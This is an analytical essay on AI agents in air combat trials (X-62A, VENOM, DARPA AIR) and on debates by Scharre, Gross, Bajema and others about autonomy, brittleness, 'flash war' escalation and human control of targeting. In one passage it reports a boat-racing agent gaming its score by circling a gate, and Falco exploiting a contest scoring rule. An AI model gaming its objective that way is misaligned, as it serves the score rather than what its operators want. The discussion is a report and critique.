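In April 2026, AI agents steered the X-62A towards airborne targets using live data from an infrared pod, which detects aircraft by their heat. The flights were part of a programme called HAVE HEAT, described for the Air Force by Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. D'Urso (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Search's 2025 observation that the X-62A used no real-world sensors is therefore out of date.

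The agents now had to work from what a sensor detected, which partly answers the most serious objection to the earlier tests. An intercept is still simpler than a dogfight, in which the opponent turns hard and tries to shoot back. Infrared sensors can also lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, which would let engineers test whether an agent can combine imperfect data from the two sensors.

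Meanwhile, the VENOM project has been converting ordinary F-16s into test aircraft. Its kit connects an AI agent to the jet's controls and sensors without changing the core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that the modified jets began flying in June 2026 and that an agent took control of one in July. The pilot took off, handed control to the agent in the air, and took it back to land.

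Valpiani, who was by then managing the work at DARPA, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information, while those on VENOM jets would have the same sensors and gaps in knowledge as human pilots. He said all earlier research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot experiences. The infrared flights in April do not quite fit that description, but the Air Force did not announce them until August. VENOM's larger advantage is that it uses aircraft like those in the operational fleet, so its results should depend less on one test jet's quirks.

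The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims at beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier research had avoided, including real sensors, larger battles, deception and uncertainty about the enemy. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems already fly mock dogfights routinely. But long-range combat depends much more on finding and identifying the enemy, and the earlier agents had the most help with those tasks.

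AIR's agents will train much as human pilots do. They will begin with dogfights, then fight one-on-one at increasing distances, then two-against-two and finally four-against-four. New pilots may need one to two years to become proficient at that last level. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. After the flights, DARPA plans to pass the agents to the CCA programme. Valpiani called this "the final step in proving out the technology", but in July 2026 the agents had only just begun flying the VENOM jets. Elsewhere he is more cautious. DARPA (2026) quotes him as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of a real war and whether people can trust it there.

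## What Paul Scharre and others conclude about AI in war

Paul Scharre draws the broadest conclusions from Heron's win. Before joining CNAS, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) and the article adapted from it, he uses Falco as an example to argue that AI agents generally fight differently from people, and that militaries will gain an advantage if they learn to use the difference. He also warns that such agents break easily.

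### An inhuman way of fighting

Scharre opens with Falco's head-on gun attack, which nobody programmed and which pilots are not allowed to practise. He then describes similar surprises in games. Against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human would choose one time in 10,000. The poker program Libratus bet up to 20 times the pot. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, gives up pieces early for advantages that appear much later.

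Scharre's examples most relevant to war are StarCraft II and Dota 2, games in which each side manoeuvres units across a map with incomplete information. The AI and human sides have the same units and resources, so he attributes the AI's wins to better command and control, meaning how a force gathers information, makes decisions and coordinates its parts. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played Dota 2, had a delay of 200 milliseconds to match human reactions, but it still countered attacks faster than people could and timed its joint attacks precisely. Scharre infers that a military with algorithms trained for command might leave its rivals "demoralized and helpless".

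The delay makes Dota 2 better evidence about command than the dogfight is, because Falco had no comparable handicap.

Scharre wants the US military to spend more on prototypes, experiments and wargames that reveal what AI does well and badly. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, he adds that finding the best use for a technology matters more than having it first. Britain led in inventing carrier aviation but fell behind Japan and the United States between the world wars because of bureaucratic squabbles.

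### How small changes defeat these agents

OpenAI Five is also Scharre's main example of brittleness. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but it played a restricted version of Dota 2, with some characters and actions off limits. Whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, or OpenAI's researchers gave the agents a new action or item, the researchers had to rework the trained model to cope with the change, which they called "surgery". Retraining from scratch would have taken too much time and money.

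The agents could also fail without an update. In one match OpenAI let the audience choose the agents' characters, and the audience picked a bad team. The agents kept to their familiar tactics, which didn't suit that team, and played poorly. Libratus also handled some situations badly, and when its human opponents found them, its developers had it work through them overnight.

In the game updates and the poker match, engineers could see what had changed or gone wrong and had time to fix it. An enemy in war can change tactics or equipment without notice, and has strong reason to when the old ones are failing. Scharre says the algorithms built for these games would not transfer to real combat, and that their brittleness could be fatal there because combat has no rules.

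The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020) reports an example from the trials themselves, in which the organisers sent a simple cruise missile against the agents. The agents had beaten it in an earlier round, but after training for harder opponents they struggled. A human pilot "would have had no problem", said Chris DeMay, who ran the Johns Hopkins laboratory's part of the work. This example is more telling than the Dota 2 updates because the agents had faced the missile before.

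### Can both claims be true?

The praise and the warning are compatible if they apply to different tasks. An agent can perform very well in conditions its designers can simulate accurately, and poorly elsewhere. Such an agent would give a military an edge in aiming guns or intercepting rockets, where the physics stays the same. It is much less promising for command and control, because an enemy commander tries to create situations that nobody has trained for. Scharre could reply that militaries use experiments and wargames to find out where their agents fail. That seems right, but then the edge depends at least as much on fixing those failures quickly as on inhuman tactics.

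It is also unclear how much credit "fighting differently" deserves. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile of Scharre, recounts another of his examples, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score more by circling through one gate than by finishing the race. Scharre calls this a clever hack and a reason to think hard before using AI in the real world. Falco's head-on attack, which suited the contest's scoring rule, arose in much the same way. Whether such a discovery is a brilliant tactic or a hack depends on how well the score matches what a military wants, which a win rate doesn't measure.

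AlphaGo has the same problem in a milder form. Its designers built it to maximise its chance of winning and ignore the margin of victory, which does no harm in Go but could be harmful in air combat.

Games are a skewed sample of conflicts. Researchers favour games that have clear scores and are easy to repeat because learning agents need both, and DARPA chose the dogfight partly for the same reason. Scharre notes that designers balance games so that the sides are roughly even, which is why a player can win just by avoiding mistakes. Wars are seldom balanced, and a side with twice as many aircraft may be able to win with worse pilots.

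One dogfight and a handful of games therefore support the modest claim that learned agents can find effective tactics that experts avoid or overlook, provided they can practise in an accurate simulator. They do not show which militaries will win wars. The agents were also specialised systems from the late 2010s and 2020. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Scharre writes mostly about general-purpose systems such as large language models, which he says have new ways of failing. The game results are a poor guide to both the strengths and the weaknesses of those systems.

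### Novel tactics in a real cockpit

AI tactics that differ from a human pilot's also have to be acceptable to the people who test them. Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, said that when DARPA moved its dogfighting AI into a real jet, many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation made test pilots "shut off the autonomy and kill the test" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

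That seems to conflict with the Air Force's report that safety pilots never used their switch during the September 2023 dogfights. Wallin may have been describing earlier flights. By the time of the dogfights, engineers had trained the agents to follow combat training rules, which prohibit Falco's usual shot. If so, the agents became acceptable partly by losing the kind of behaviour that Scharre admires.

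Wallin's CNAS report *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that novel tactics can hinder adoption even when they improve performance. It recommends that developers work with operators from the start and make the software's choices explainable to them. It also recommends that the Pentagon supply shared, validated simulators, which is sensible given how much Falco's tactics depended on the simulator it trained in.

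Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at the report's launch. He expects military AI to need updates within hours or days during a war, and suggested that combat units might have to do some of the testing themselves. This would be like the "surgery" OpenAI used to change a trained model, but done during combat and with much less time to check the result. He also worried that the race with China would cut testing short, so that flaws would first appear in battle.

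### The argument from speed

Shanahan worries about the rush to field AI, while Scharre worries about what happens once both sides have fielded it. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book, Scharre describes a "gunslinger advantage" and says militaries are likely to automate where a split second decides who shoots first, as in a gun duel between fighter aircraft.

In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre explains how automation in war could spread. He recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made bad decisions, but made them faster. If speed wins enough battles, the United States has to automate too, even if its commanders don't want to. Drone swarms add to the pressure. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre argues that defenders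 will respond to swarms with more autonomy, until people can no longer supervise everything the machines do.

Each side's machines would then react to the other's faster than anyone could follow. Trading algorithms have already caused "flash crashes" on stock markets in this way, and exchanges now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Countries at war have nobody who can halt the fighting like this. A "flash war" could escalate beyond what either government intended, and neither could safely stop alone, because the first side to switch off its machines would be exposed to the other's.

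The argument is strong because it assumes little. It doesn't require machines to be wise or malicious, or leaders to want to give up control. Militaries have also already accepted the principle in one area, air and missile defence, where countries have had systems with automatic modes since at least the 1980s. Once the crew of a US warship switches this mode on, the system can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without further approval, because people would be too slow.

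Scharre does not expect a flash war soon. He thinks warfare too fast for people to manage might arrive in 30 or 40 years, and earlier in cyberspace. Aircraft and missiles would still take time to travel. He estimates that a missile might need 20 minutes to reach its target, an exchange of missiles might last several hours, and even a very fast ground invasion would take days.

These delays weaken the comparison with a flash crash. In twenty minutes, people could not assign a defence to each of a thousand incoming drones, but a president might have time to call an adversary. Governments might therefore lose control of individual engagements but keep some control over whether the war continues, whereas Scharre fears they would lose both.

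Militaries do not always respond to pressure by automating further. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were formally in control both times, but Scharre says automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system was working. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. It could manage without the system against a much weaker enemy, but a country under heavy missile attack might have to leave such a system running.

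### Aiming is not choosing a target

The trials bear on only the first step of this argument, because they tested flying and aiming but not deciding whom to attack.

Scharre explains why that is harder. Suppose a drone sees someone in a dark alley holding a long object. AI could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can, because engineers can collect thousands of labelled pictures. But whether the person is an enemy depends on context, since civilians in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a person with a shovel could be an enemy who has just buried a bomb.

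Falco's speed mattered only after the fight had begun, so a commander could have approved the attack a minute earlier without reducing Falco's advantage. The 5–0 result therefore supports letting software handle the manoeuvring but not letting it pick the target.

The best reply is that competition could still lead militaries from automated dogfighting to weapons that choose their own targets. C4ISRNET's *AI regulators fear getting drowned out by hype of wars* (2024) opens with a simulated head-on attack much like Falco's and moves on to such weapons within a few lines. In the article, Natasha Bajema, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains how one could lead to the other. She calls speed a possible "slippery slope", because each function that a military automates quickens the fighting and makes it more tempting to automate the next. She doubts that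 anyone in the middle of a battle between China and the United States would say, "Hold on, we can't let the machine do that".

Her reply is strongest where approving each target would take longer than the attack itself, as in a defence against a swarm. Jamming also makes it harder to keep a human in control. Nick Colosimo, an engineer at BAE Systems, told The Economist that he doubts radio links to uncrewed aircraft will ever be dependable enough for remote piloting in war. Ukrainian developers have worked on drones that finish an attack on their own when the pilot loses contact, though by then the pilot has already chosen the target.

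Bajema's slope is a prediction about what commanders will accept, so no dogfight can confirm it. The war on Iran is more relevant evidence. Scharre writes in Foreign Policy that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help prioritise targets and plan strikes. AI is therefore already used in targeting as a planning aid, which has little to do with winning a gun duel by a fraction of a second.

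### Wingmen or weapons to restrict

Many people who work on combat aircraft conclude more narrowly from the trials that AI should help pilots. DARPA's Dan Javorsek told The Economist that he wanted "a redistribution of cognitive workload within the cockpit". Pilots still have to turn or accelerate to improve the odds of a shot, and he thought software could do that for them. Colosimo added that removing the pilot saves little, because the cockpit and life-support systems make up only 1–2% of a plane's weight.

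Soon after the contest, Bassler (2020) wrote that some people saw it as the end of an era, like the shift from cavalry to tanks, while sceptics pointed to its unrealistic conditions. In *The Future of Air Warfare*, he proposed using AI as a "virtual second-seater". Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, would give the AI its own aircraft but still have it support a human pilot.

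These proposals are closer to what the trials tested, since people would still choose the targets. But they need an AI that people can work with, and Scharre doubts that "teammate" is the right model. He points out that agents for Diplomacy, a board game that depends on cooperation, must learn from human games because agents trained only by self-play behave differently from people. Heron's Brett Darcey had a similar worry about giving Falco a human wingman. Winning dogfights is weak evidence that an agent would make a good wingman.

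Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons see the same events as a warning. Wired's *A Dogfight Renews Concerns About AI's Lethal Potential* discussed Falco's win alongside a 2015 open letter that urged governments to ban work on lethal AI weapons. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind were among the first to sign the letter, and Falco used a technique that DeepMind had popularised. In the article, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington saw a "tension between meaningful human control" and some of AI's military advantages.

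After Frank Kendall's flight in the X-62A, Fortune (2024) reported both his willingness to trust AI with launch decisions and a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who has led efforts to negotiate limits, told C4ISRNET that weapons of this kind were an "Oppenheimer moment". His government's 2024 conference in Vienna drew more than 1,000 delegates from 144 countries. The United Nations had set 2026 as the target for agreeing rules, and Kmentt warned that the chance to act preventively would then be gone.

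The trials give these campaigners a vivid example but little support, because they object to machines deciding whom to kill. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and an AI may lack the political and strategic knowledge to judge that. This question arises less in a duel between two fighters than in almost any other form of combat, so the campaigners' case doesn't depend on Falco's 5–0 win.

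Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on advanced weapons, told C4ISRNET that a single pixel can make a machine vision system mistake a civilian for a combatant. This problem could not arise in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

### Critics of *Four Battlegrounds*

The economist Daniel Gross doubts that AI will transform war as soon as Scharre's book suggests. In *Comment on Scharre*, he reads the book as saying that the age of AI warfare has arrived, and answers that it still had not by late 2024. Ukraine was fighting a largely conventional war of artillery and attrition, and the war in Gaza resembled earlier guerrilla wars.

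Gross thinks the hard part is getting sensors, weapons, software and organisations to work together. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to build such "systems of systems" and failed because they were too complex. He expects AI to be useful sooner in work such as maintenance, recruitment and logistics. One planning tool from the 1980s reportedly saved as much money in the Gulf War as DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. The trials left out nearly everything that Gross considers difficult, which is a good reason not to generalise from them.

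Gross makes Scharre sound more impatient than he is. The *Hyperwar* excerpt calls a war beyond human control unlikely in the near or even medium term. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, Scharre blames slow adoption on "sclerotic bureaucracies", slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, which is close to Gross's diagnosis. Scharre and Gross differ more over urgency. In Foreign Affairs (2026), Scharre warns that competitors will eclipse the US military if it fails to adapt. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong makes the opposite complaint to Gross's in *Book review*, giving *Four Battlegrounds* about a 95% chance of failing to create enough urgency about understanding AI.

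Gross's picture of a world still waiting for military AI looks dated now that AI has been used against Iran. This weakens his wider argument less, because he expected AI to take over routine parts of jobs such as identifying targets while people kept making the decisions that need judgement.

Gross also thinks that deeper change may not happen until a major war, when the consequences of failure make governments accept more risk. His slower timetable is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a major war is also when Shanahan would expect the least time for testing and when Bajema thinks officers would be least willing to hold a machine back.
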